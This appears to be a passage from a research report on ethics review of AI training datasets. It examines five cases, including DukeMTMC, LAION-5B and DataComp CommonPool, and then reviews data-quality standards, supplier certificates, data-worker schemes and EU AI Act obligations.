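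Of 16 researchers interviewed about an ethics review tied to funding, four could name a specific change they had made, and six others expected the review to affect later decisions. One researcher said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished, so this kind of review can still come too late to affect a dataset.

The results probably make the scheme look better than it is. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, a third of the small projects did not answer the survey, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. The panel eventually approved everything, so the first year also doesn't show how researchers would react to a refusal.

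### Comparing the causes

| Proposed cause | Main support | Kind of evidence | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal duty | Ada Lovelace Institute; Bernstein and colleagues | Observed effect | Why plans don't reach a board |
| Little credit for data work | Zhao and colleagues; Scheuerman and colleagues | Stated reason and a pattern in papers | Why creators spend little time on care |
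| Cost and delay | Orr and Crawford; Zhao and colleagues; Ada Lovelace Institute | Stated reason | Why few creators volunteer for extra checks |
| Scale | Orr and Crawford | Stated reason | Why nobody inspects all the contents |
| Unclear responsibility | Orr and Crawford; Zhao and colleagues | Stated reason | Why questions about consent and pay go unanswered |
| Boards without expertise | Ada Lovelace Institute | Stated by researchers and board members | Why some reviews are poor |
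| Fear of written records | None directly | Inference from lawyers' influence | Possibly, why documents leave things out |
| Buyers who do not ask | Zhao and colleagues | One supplier's account | Why careful work brings little commercial reward |

The best-supported explanation is that researchers often don't have to seek review. Workshop participants said that many projects with severe privacy and consent problems do not have to go to a board, and Bernstein and colleagues report that most AI research at Stanford proceeds without board review. Researchers who went through Stanford's compulsory review were willing to repeat it, which suggests that many of them had not been strongly opposed to review but had never been required to do it.

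The other causes matter more when review is optional. A grant is worth two hours and a page of writing, but a creator with a deadline next week and no duty to seek review may well decide that review is too much work.

### When no review is the right answer

The low rate of ethics review is partly appropriate. WorldStrat, one of the datasets in Orr and Crawford's study, consists of satellite images, and a committee set up to protect research participants would find little to review in most of them. One company told the Ada Lovelace Institute that much of its AI research doesn't involve human subjects or their data. It reviews the wider effects of such projects through a separate process, which seems more suitable.

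Even when people are involved, the burden of review can outweigh its benefits. The institute cites documented cases of researchers who abandoned projects because of delays in ethics review. These cases are a good argument for giving low-risk work a quick first look, with a full review only for projects that need one. At Stanford, 25 of the 35 small proposals went through without a reply from the researchers. But the panel had raised new risks on 18 of those 25, so a quick look can still be useful.

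Research that holds companies to account is a harder case. Bernstein and colleagues mention an audit that found gender-recognition software was less accurate for women with dark skin. Such an audit needs pictures of faces, and the company being audited would often prefer to avoid it. Some researchers see boards as preoccupied with their institution's reputation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute mentions reports of companies changing research findings to protect their own reputations. A board preoccupied with reputation could use worries about consent to delay an embarrassing study. The best protection is to limit the review to risks to the people pictured and set a deadline for the decision.

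None of these arguments covers a large collection of identifiable faces that a team scrapes to build a commercial product, because such a dataset contains data about people, carries more than minimal risk, and has nobody accountable for it.

### What interviews cannot settle

Interviews can reveal possible causes, but they are a poor way to rank them. Eighteen prominent creators and 30 with an interest in fairness can't represent the whole field, and someone who never thought of going to an ethics board has no decision to explain. People also tend to give reasons that reflect well on them, so they may cite a lack of money rather than admit they didn't care.

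Company staff, who were reluctant to talk to Orr and Crawford, may be the most important group missing from their interviews, because companies hold some of the largest private datasets. Two recent studies of other groups suggest ways to get franker answers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which is about product managers, a large technology company invited its own employees and partners to take part and assured them that it would not see the data, but this lets the company control who hears about the study. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) kept senior authors out of interviews, with two exceptions, so that participants would not have to discuss their conduct with someone they knew or might need a reference from.

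Interviews also cannot show whether more review would lead to better datasets. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier work on conference ethics reviews did not consider whether the reviews shape research. Stanford surveyed researchers about whether their projects had changed, but did not compare those projects with similar ones that had no review.

A funder could run an experiment to separate some of the causes. It could offer one randomly chosen group of dataset creators a free review within a week, require the same review of a second group, and leave a third alone. If most of the first group accepted, cost and delay would seem to be the main obstacles. If few did, the lack of a requirement would seem more important. Comparing consent records and workers' pay across the three groups would show whether the reviews had made any difference to the data.

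## Five datasets, with and without review

Following particular datasets from collection to release and beyond shows what each check caught or missed better than interviews and surveys, which record what people say about review. A university board approved DukeMTMC, the first of the five datasets here. The creators of LAION-5B and DataComp CommonPool scraped links from the web, and Meta and Sony paid people to appear in the other two.

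### DukeMTMC: approval for a different study

In March 2014, eight cameras near the chapel at Duke University in North Carolina each recorded 85 minutes of video of students walking between classes. The computer scientist Carlo Tomasi and his team wanted to test software that follows people from one camera's view to another's. Their dataset has more than two million frames and shows about 2,000 people.

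The team put up posters at the entrances to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody got in touch. Tomasi did not mention consent forms, according to The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019). The lack of requests is weak evidence that people agreed, since a student hurrying to class may not have read the poster or guessed where the footage would end up.

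The Duke team departed from the plan that the university's ethics board had approved. That plan was to film in a "defined indoor space" and give the data only to researchers who asked for it, as Michael Schoenfeld, Duke's vice president for public affairs, explained in The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). Instead, the team filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website, which Schoenfeld called a "significant deviation from the approved protocol". In a letter of apology, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), Tomasi acknowledged both deviations. He wrote that he had thought he was following the board's guidelines but had failed to consult the board "at critical junctures", and that it was not to blame.

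The condition on access probably mattered more than the one on location. If researchers had needed to ask for the data, the team could have refused some requests and would at least have known who had a copy. Schoenfeld said Duke had no way of knowing what people had done with the data.

The board investigated only in 2019, after press reports. By then the download page had been public for more than two years, and comparing it with the approved plan would have revealed the problem in minutes. A board that relies on researchers to report changes will miss any they leave out, but US rules also let it observe a study or send someone else to do so.

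In *Duke MTMC Dataset*, Harvey (2021) traced the footage through more than 100 research papers. The users included two Chinese military academies and four Chinese companies that have supplied face recognition software to police: SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk. Microsoft, IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security were also connected with research that used it. Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition, but other researchers used the footage to build a dataset for recognising faces in low-resolution video. Harvey points out that all the uses he found fitted the dataset's published aim of speeding up progress in tracking people across cameras.

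Following the approved plan might not have prevented all of this. Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019) describes two similar projects, one filmed in a San Francisco café by Stanford researchers and one on a Colorado campus. Both drew a backlash even though ethics boards had approved them. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who chairs a committee of ethics board leaders, explained that when researchers observe people in public, a board mainly asks whether anyone can be identified and whether that could harm them. Sharing the data afterwards isn't itself research, so the board may have little authority over it.

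Duke closed the website on 25 April 2019. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined whether withdrawals work. They collected papers citing DukeMTMC or datasets derived from it and read about a fifth of them. They found 73 uses in papers published in 2020, which suggests about 365 for that year in the whole collection. Only one of the 73 involved the original dataset, and 63 involved DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures of the same people that was still available to download.

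Some of those researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawal, because papers take months to appear. Others may not have known about it, since the apology appeared in a student newspaper and the dataset's old web address produced only an error message. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators announce a withdrawal explicitly and try to make the notice visible wherever copies or derived datasets remain. They also tentatively suggest that conferences review proposals for datasets before anyone collects the data.

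Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence of commercial use, which the dataset's licence prohibited. But they note that government use, which isn't commercial, can raise concerns at least as serious.

The people filmed had little chance of finding out whether they were in the dataset. Several readers asked The Duke Chronicle how to check, but the newspaper could not obtain a list of names. There may never have been one, because the research didn't need names.

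### LAION-5B: illegal images behind a few links in billions

LAION, a non-profit, built LAION-5B with unpaid volunteers and sponsorship from Hugging Face and Stability AI. The team took image links and their captions from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and used an AI model to score how well each caption matched its image. It kept the roughly 5.85 billion pairs that scored above a threshold. LAION published only the links and captions, so users download the images from the original websites.

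The datasheet in *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, states that nobody notified the people in the pictures. The team wrote that it respected each website's robots.txt file, which lists what automated programs should not access, and "thus users consent to their sites being crawled". It acknowledged, however, that the people in a photograph might not have agreed to its upload. Anyone who wanted a picture removed could contact the website or ask LAION to delete the link.

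The datasheet also describes two outside checks. The University of Washington's Human Subjects Division told the team that the project did not need ethics board review, because the data was public and the team did not intervene with the people in it. The university was deciding only whether its rules applied and did not assess whether the dataset was safe. The team also wrote that the NeurIPS ethics review had found no serious ethical issues. By the time of that review, the dataset had probably been public for months, because LAION began releasing it on 31 March 2022. Probably neither check included a search of the images.

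LAION had done some checking itself, using filters meant to detect illegal material. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported that the filters had missed many hundreds of known CSAM (child sexual abuse material) images.

Most of the detection relied on hashes, which are short codes computed from images. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known illegal images, and tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compare new images with those lists, so the researchers could find matches without viewing any abuse. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child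 Protection confirmed them where possible. Thiel also used AI classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, and outside organisations then verified many of them.

The investigation found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, or about one in 5.8 million. That is too rare for a random sample to find reliably, but LAION could have run a targeted search before release. The observatory recommends that creators of future datasets check their images against the known lists, and a reviewer could have asked LAION whether it had done so.

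LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before the official publication date of Stanford's report. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually give an organisation time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and earlier notice would have let LAION take the links down sooner.

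LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes supplied by its partners and removed 2,236 links as a result, including Stanford's 1,008. It estimates that most of the others no longer worked. LAION also removed links to children's private information that Human Rights Watch had reported, although it could not confirm that all of them were sensitive.

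LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to suspected abuse images known to its partners. It isn't an upper bound on all the illegal images that the original dataset linked to, because there may have been others that nobody had reported. The new version is probably safer than the count alone suggests, since LAION also removed about 65 million links that its software rated as very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. A stricter version leaves out 176 million.

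These larger deletions also let people who still have the old dataset remove everything missing from the new version without learning which of the millions of links led to illegal images. Users of the new version must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research, but LAION can only urge people with old copies to switch.

Removing links doesn't change a model that has already learned from the images. LAION had warned in its datasheet against using models trained on the raw dataset in production, but chose a licence that permits commercial use. Developers used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Stanford recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging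 Face.

### DataComp CommonPool: an inspection by sample

A different team released DataComp CommonPool in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. It has 12.8 billion image links with captions, also from Common Crawl, and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Its creators wrote that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. As precautions, they filtered out sexual and toxic material and ran a program that marked the position of each face it found. The download software blurs those faces unless the user turns blurring off. A user could instead misuse the marks to extract the faces.

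The creators found that models trained on the blurred pictures performed about as well as models trained on the originals. In their test, their face detector found 90.5% of the faces and a commercial one from Amazon found 93.8%, so some faces were bound to stay unblurred in a collection this large.

For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded the dataset's smallest official version in April 2025, two years after the dataset's release. This version was a random selection of 12.8 million links, or 0.1% of the total, and about a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read the text in the images and flag possible personal information, then checked the flagged items by hand because the software made many mistakes.

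They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. They did not estimate how many of these the full dataset contains, but they did make an estimate for résumés:

1. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" produced 3,770 items, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded.
2. After removing illegible documents, obvious fakes and anything that wasn't a résumé or cover letter, the researchers had 805.
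3. They looked for each person online and counted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a university. This left 168.
4. Because the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, 168 suggests about 168,000 in the whole. The researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 136,000 to 200,000.

The true number of real people's résumés could be much higher, because the search was mainly in English and someone without a public profile could not pass the third step. If all 805 documents were genuine, the total would be about 805,000. Some of the 168 revealed a disability, a criminal record check or the birth dates of the applicant's children, and at least 11 gave a home address. People had presumably shared these details only to get a job.

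In a random sample of 100,000 images, the researchers found 1,445 in which Amazon's detector found a face and the creators' program found none. A manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them, and most of the rest were drawings. Scaled up to 12.8 billion images, this gives about 109 million with unblurred human faces, with an interval of 100 million to 119 million.

This figure is also a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both programs missed and pictures in which the creators' program found only some of the faces. But most of the 854 images had very small faces, which would often be hard to recognise, so fewer than 100 million people are at real risk of identification. Forty-eight of the images clearly showed a child under 13. At the same rate, the full dataset would have about six million such images.

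The researchers' own ethics board decided that the inspection was not human-subjects research, because the data came from the web. The decision even covered their searches for named people on LinkedIn and elsewhere. Four of the six authors were at the University of Washington, whose staff had given LAION a similar answer. The decision is understandable under rules that treat public data leniently, but it is strange to class a photographed passport as public merely because a program could download it. The researchers still stored the images on a secure server, and they reworded captions and added false details to their published examples so that nobody could trace the people.

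Hong and colleagues don't report that the DataComp datasets were withdrawn. By the time they wrote, users had downloaded the datasets, including smaller subsets, 2.2 million times. The creators intended them for academic research, but the licence allows commercial use. People can use a search tool on Hugging Face to find their own pictures and request removal, but they first have to suspect that the pictures are there. Nearly a fifth of the failed downloads were due to websites refusing access, but the dataset still contained the captions and links for those images.

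The inspection could still affect people who use the dataset. Hong and colleagues argue that privacy laws can apply to companies that train models on it, even where those laws don't apply to the academics who compiled it. Unlike the GDPR, the California and Oregon laws they examine exempt much of the personal data on public websites, and the researchers want lawmakers to narrow that exemption.

### Casual Conversations and the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark

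Meta, then called Facebook, paid the people who appear in its Casual Conversations dataset. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which has more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 adults, recorded in several US states. The participants agreed to the use of their likenesses and stated their own age and gender, and trained annotators classified their skin tone. The dataset is for testing whether AI systems work equally well for different groups. In one test, the five winning programs from a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos) did worse on some groups, including people with darker skin.

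Mittal and colleagues gave Casual Conversations full regulatory marks, which implies that an institution approved the project, but they based the marks on public documents, not Meta's records. Meta released a second version of the dataset in 2023, with 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants from seven countries.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark has a similar purpose. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues introduced it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, 2025). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony obtained their consent, paid them and lets them withdraw later. It can delete a person's images from its own copy of the dataset, but it depends on other users to delete them from theirs.

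Publication in *Nature* means that independent experts reviewed the paper. Peer reviewers don't normally inspect signed consent forms or payment records, so their approval doesn't independently confirm that each participant understood the form and was paid.

A review by a company's own staff leaves the same question open. Hiring an outside board would help, but the company would still choose the board, pay it and decide what to show it. If a vendor recruits the participants, the board may never see how the vendor explained the project to them. A company could reduce these doubts by publishing the consent form, pay rates and the reviewers' decision, and by letting an outsider contact a random sample of participants.

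No privacy failure like those at Duke or LAION seems to have come to light for either dataset. This is encouraging, but an outsider would need to talk to a participant to find out whether they felt pressured to sign.

### Comparing the five

| Dataset | Size | How people came to be in it | How they could ask to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | About 2,000 people | The team filmed them outdoors, with posters as notice | Contact details on the posters |
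| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion links | The team scraped links from the web | Ask the website or LAION |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion links | The team scraped links from the web | Search for themselves on Hugging Face |
| Casual Conversations | 3,011 people | Meta paid them and they agreed | Ask Meta |
| Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark | 1,981 people | Sony paid them and they agreed | Withdraw consent |

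The first three had some form of opt-out, but most people would have had no reason to use it. Participants in the last two at least know that a company has their picture and which one to ask. None of the five arrangements guarantees deletion of copies that others have downloaded.

DukeMTMC is the clearest evidence that approval doesn't ensure compliance, but it is also evidence that the board had chosen useful conditions. Limiting access to researchers who requested it would have addressed much of what later went wrong, even though US rules discourage boards from weighing the long-range effects of research. A second check just before release could have caught both departures from the plan while the team still had the only copy.

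Outsiders could inspect LAION-5B and CommonPool because both datasets were open, and they found serious problems that the creators' own filters had missed. A company that keeps a similar collection private avoids this scrutiny, and Hong and colleagues worry that their work could encourage developers to be even more secretive. But openness also let the datasets spread. Giving inspectors access before the public would keep most of the benefit of openness and make it possible to remove harmful material before it spread.

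Consent worked for Sony's benchmark, but CommonPool has more than a million times as many images. In the sample of 100,000 images from CommonPool, the creators' program detected faces in about a quarter, which would be about 3.2 billion images in the full dataset. Paying one dollar for each of those images would cost about $3.2 billion, not including the cost of finding the people in them.

But the datasets differ in size partly because they have different purposes. Meta and Sony built theirs to test systems, which takes far fewer images than training a general image generator. Their examples show that a company can build a useful test set with consent, but not how large a training set built with consent could be. Some training tasks also need much less data than others.

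### Why these cases cannot measure the effect of review

These five datasets are well documented because something went wrong with them or because their creators wanted to set an example, so they may not be typical. This selection also makes ethics boards' successes harder to see. If a board persuades a team to film only volunteers or to abandon a bad plan, there is no scandal to report and perhaps no dataset to study.

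The cases also differ in too many other ways. Sony's benchmark had paid participants, a large company behind it and a narrow purpose, while LAION-5B had unpaid volunteers and billions of links. If one caused less harm than the other, any of these differences could be the reason. The search for harm also varied from case to case. Stanford searched LAION-5B for illegal images, Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool for personal information, and Harvey followed the Duke footage through research papers. A problem found in only one case may be absent from the others, or nobody may have looked for it there.

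To estimate how much harm review prevents, researchers would need to compare many reviewed and unreviewed datasets of similar size and purpose, inspecting them all in the same way. Even then, creators who volunteer for review may already be more careful. Assigning review at random would deal with that problem, provided the researchers also counted the projects that changed or stopped before release.

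## External standards and certificates that apply to datasets

Few buyers have the time or skill to search a dataset as Stanford's researchers searched LAION-5B. It is easier to ask whether the dataset, or the company selling it, meets an external standard. Standards now cover data quality, how a company manages its AI work, and narrower matters such as licences and workers' pay. The EU and California have also passed laws about training data. But hardly any of these standards and laws require an outsider to examine a particular dataset, and nobody publishes a count of users for most of them.

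### Data quality: ISO/IEC 5259 and a European draft

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for machine learning. Part 1 gives an overview and defines terms. Part 2 contains a model of data quality, ways to measure it and guidance on reporting the results, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5259-2* (2024). Part 3 sets requirements for a data quality management system, and ISO (2024) sells the document for 159 Swiss francs. Part 4 describes working processes, including the labelling of training data, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024). Part 5 is for an organisation's governing body (IEC, 2025).

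Suppose that 190,000 of the hypothetical lab's 200,000 night-time photographs have an age label. The lab could report that this label is 95% complete, and a buyer could compare that figure with one measured the same way for another collection. The lab and the buyer have to decide for themselves whether 95% is good enough, because that depends on how the photographs will be used.

Part 3 leaves even more to the lab. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" because its requirements are meant to suit organisations of any type or size. The lab would design its own process, and an auditor would mainly check whether that process had the required elements and whether the lab followed it.

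ISO doesn't certify anyone. A certification body could audit a company against Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259, but a claim of "ISO 5259 certification" means little if it doesn't name the part. The iTeh Standards shop page for *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025) includes a "Get Certified" invitation and sponsored listings for certification bodies, although Part 1 is only an overview with definitions and examples.

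The series is mostly about whether data suits its task. A face dataset can be accurate, complete and representative even if nobody in it agreed to be included.

European standards bodies are drafting a dataset standard, prEN 18284, to support the EU's AI Act. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the standard covers requirements and guidance for creating and managing datasets, with metrics for qualities such as representativeness and correctness. James Davenport, who leads the working group responsible, outlined the June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft covers each stage of a dataset's life, from planning through raw data, annotation and release to maintenance and retirement. It also covers data that an attacker has corrupted, and calls for test data to be independent of training data in meaning, presumably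 so that a system can't score well on reworded training examples.

A section on retiring datasets is welcome, because many researchers kept using images from DukeMTMC after it was withdrawn. Some of the legal language is harder to turn into a technical requirement. For example, the AI Act allows developers to use sensitive personal data to look for bias only where this is "strictly necessary", and Davenport asked how anyone could standardise that phrase.

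The standard is unfinished, so nobody can comply with it yet. Work began in September 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as a project in August 2026. The European committee developing it has published 18 other standards and has 35 in development, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. The published ones include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

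### ISO/IEC 42001 is about the organisation

Data suppliers are more likely to advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 than any other. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, the Estonian standards body EVS describes the standard as the first international one for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, records and internal checks an organisation uses to control its work.

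An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, several of them about data. These require the organisation to document how it acquires and selects data, set quality requirements and make sure its data meets them, and have a process for recording provenance. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability, so two certified companies may have committed to quite different sets of controls.

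An outside certification body examines a company's AI management system before issuing a certificate. It normally returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment every three years. iTeh Standards (2025) describes this as third-party conformity assessment, though the company still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules specifically for bodies that certify AI management systems, only in July 2025. Before then, certifiers mostly had to rely on general rules for auditing any management system.

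The auditor checks a sample of the company's records. In a company with 300 datasets, the auditor might read the provenance records for ten and find them in order, without opening the face dataset that a customer later buys. If one record is missing, the company can usually correct the fault and get or keep its certificate. The company also sets its own quality requirements, so an auditor could properly certify a company whose targets don't meet a particular customer's needs.

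ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids a certified company to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. The same reasoning applies to a dataset.

### One supplier's certificate

Defined.ai sells training data and labelling services. Its *AI Governance* (2026) page says the company holds certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and for two other standards, on information security and privacy. The page's heading, "Certified Data for Safer AI Workflows", describes the data as certified, although the company holds the certificates. The page says that for a data provider, ISO/IEC 42001 means an independent audit of how it sources, labels and governs data "across the full AI data lifecycle".

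That could be true of Defined.ai's audit, but the standard doesn't guarantee it. The page doesn't name the certification body or give the certificate's number or scope, the short statement of what the auditors covered. A buyer would need to read the scope.

Defined.ai collects and labels data, runs a marketplace, evaluates models and supports multilingual AI agents. If the scope mentioned only the agents, the data controls might apply to the agents' training data rather than the recordings customers buy. If it mentioned only labelling, it would not cover how the recordings were obtained. Some datasets and services come from partners. Defined.ai says it vets them and requires explicit consent and fair compensation, but a buyer would want to know whether the auditors had examined that vetting.

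A useful scope might read "collection, annotation and licensing of speech, text, image and video datasets, including datasets obtained from partners". The certificate should also name the sites covered, the dates of validity and the company that signs the sales contract (the website's copyright notice names DefinedCrowd). The buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability to see whether Defined.ai kept the controls on acquisition, quality and provenance. Finally, the buyer should check that a recognised accreditation body oversees the certifier.

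From all that, the buyer would know that auditors had examined the right part of the business, but not whether they had examined the right dataset. The dataset's own records are more useful for checking that. Defined.ai says it documents contributor consent, data lineage, demographic coverage and bias assessment for every dataset, so a customer can reasonably ask to see those records for the dataset it is buying.

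The company's strongest claims are about the AI Act. It says that its certificate "directly addresses" the Act's requirements and that buyers using its data in high-risk systems have independently audited evidence of compliance. But under the Act, the suitability of data depends on the purpose of the buyer's system. Recordings of young city-dwellers might be suitable for a car's voice controls but not for a hospital system that processes elderly patients' speech. The supplier's auditor could not have assessed a use that the buyer had not yet chosen. The European committee has also written a management standard for the Act, EN 18286, instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001.

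### Licences: Fairly Trained

Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies generative AI models whose developers had permission to use the training data. This claim is narrow, which makes the certificate easier to interpret than a broader one. Under its *Licensed Model Certification*, all the data must be covered by a contract with someone who has the necessary rights, carry a suitable open licence, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. The developer must also have a thorough process for checking suppliers' rights and for recording the data used in each training run. In its launch statement, Fairly Trained said it would not certify models that rely on fair use, the US copyright exception that many AI companies cite.

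Developers apply in writing, answer any further questions and are evaluated again each year. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $6,500 in the first year, which would not fund much of an inspection, and the organisation does not carry one out. "A lot of this is trust-based right now," Ed Newton-Rex, who founded the organisation after leaving the image-generator company Stability AI, said in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. He added that his team did not go into companies' systems. He thought this adequate because companies that train without licences were fairly open about it.

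That argument was sensible in early 2024, when the certificate was new and a company had little to gain from a false claim. It gets weaker as the certificate becomes more valuable. If a large customer required the certificate, a developer with a few unlicensed sources would have a reason to leave them out of its answers.

The Fairly Trained certificate also defines consent more narrowly than a data subject might expect. A licence from a record label or stock-image library counts as consent, whether or not the library asked the people in its pictures. Open licences qualify too, so a model trained on suitably licensed photographs from the hypothetical lab might meet the data-source rule although nobody had asked the people in them. The certificate is about rights in creative work, so a buyer would be mistaken to treat it as a privacy check.

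### Provenance: the Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has a standard for describing where data came from. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 of the alliance's affiliates, including IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote the first version, published in July 2024. A committee at OASIS, a non-profit that develops open technical standards, is now revising it. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat sponsored the committee's launch.

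The standard is a set of fields, like a Croissant file, but the companies that wrote it intended it for all kinds of business data. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Lisa Bobbitt of Cisco, who co-chairs the OASIS committee, lists eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. The basic fields include who issued the data, how they produced it, where they store and process it, and what the licence permits. She lists no field for workers' pay or an ethics review.

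One field distinguishes the issuer of a dataset from its original source. Montgomery (2024) explains in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency* that third parties can republish data as if it were their own. A buyer who knows both names can ask the source whether the seller had permission. Companies that combine data from many places often don't say how it was collected, so a compulsory field for the collection method would at least show when this information is missing.

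OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft standard for provenance metadata, dated 7 May 2026, to public comment until 12 June. The dataset's creator or seller fills in the metadata fields, and the standard has no certificate. ISO and IEC are also developing a provenance standard, ISO/IEC 5181, which had reached its final draft by July 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181* (2026).

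### Data workers: guidance and a certificate

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, has published five guidelines for teams that hire data workers. Partnership on AI's *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources* gives them as follows:

- pay above the local living wage;
- run a pilot before starting the full project;
- choose suitable workers for the task;
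- give them instructions or training materials that someone has verified;
- set up clear and regular ways to communicate.

The guidance on pay is the most concrete. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) tells teams to consider the worker's location, the difficulty of the task and time spent on related activities when setting pay. Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024) asks whether a team has counted the time workers spend finding tasks, training and reading instructions, and whether it pays for everything they complete.

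Counting that time can change the answer. Suppose the living wage is $10 an hour and the hypothetical lab pays 5 cents a photograph. Someone who labels one every 15 seconds does 240 an hour and earns $12, which appears to be enough. But if she also spends 20 unpaid minutes finding tasks and reading instructions for each hour of labelling, she earns $12 for 80 minutes of work, or $9 an hour.

Partnership on AI's guidelines depend on companies checking themselves. It encourages companies to publish transparency reports, but when it consulted on questions for companies to ask their vendors, it had not specified what answers or evidence it expected. Its *Public Comment* explains that working arrangements vary a lot and that the organization was wary of setting an arbitrary ceiling. This is understandable, but a vendor can simply answer "we pay fairly", and a buyer can't compare that with another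 vendor's payroll records.

Fairwork, a non-profit that grew out of research at Oxford and the Berlin Social Science Center, describes a scheme for companies that commission labelling, content moderation and similar work in *Certification for the human labour behind AI*. Fairwork examines contracts, payroll records and complaints, interviews managers, and collects anonymous testimony from workers. It won't continue if a company obstructs its contact with workers. According to its published timings, the stages up to an agreed plan for improvements take between 23 and 40 weeks.

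Fairwork's certificate covers a defined project, so it is much closer to a certificate for a dataset than ISO/IEC 42001 is. A company gets the first level, Onboard, once Fairwork has examined the project and the company has agreed to a binding plan to correct any problems, so workers may still be waiting for the improvements. For the higher level, Endorsed, Fairwork must verify that the company has made them. Fairwork publishes its report only if the parties agree, and a company can instead buy a confidential audit.

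### Legal duties in the EU and California

These schemes are all voluntary. The EU's AI Act is compulsory, but its main rule on datasets, Article 10, does not apply directly to most people who make them. It binds providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or identifies people in a crowd by their faces. A provider's training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The provider must also know where the data came from and why any personal data was originally collected, and must check the data for bias and gaps.

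If the hypothetical lab only releases its photographs for research, it has no duty under Article 10. A company that later uses them in a high-risk system does have that duty, and it will need information that only the lab can provide.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the data governance duties stay the same, but the amendment gives developers a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

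Even when Article 10 applies, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, including face identification, must use an outside assessor unless they have fully applied the relevant official European standards. An outside assessor can inspect the training data where its work requires this. Finishing these standards could reduce outside checks of face recognition software, because providers that follow them may choose to assess their own systems.

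Under Article 53, anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, must publish a summary of its training content. The official template requires the names of the main public datasets, the types of licensed and user data, and the websites that supplied the most scraped material. New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, by demanding information and imposing fines. The amendment did not change that date, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Someone in the lab's photographs might learn from a summary that a developer had scraped the photo-sharing site, but not whether it had used her picture.

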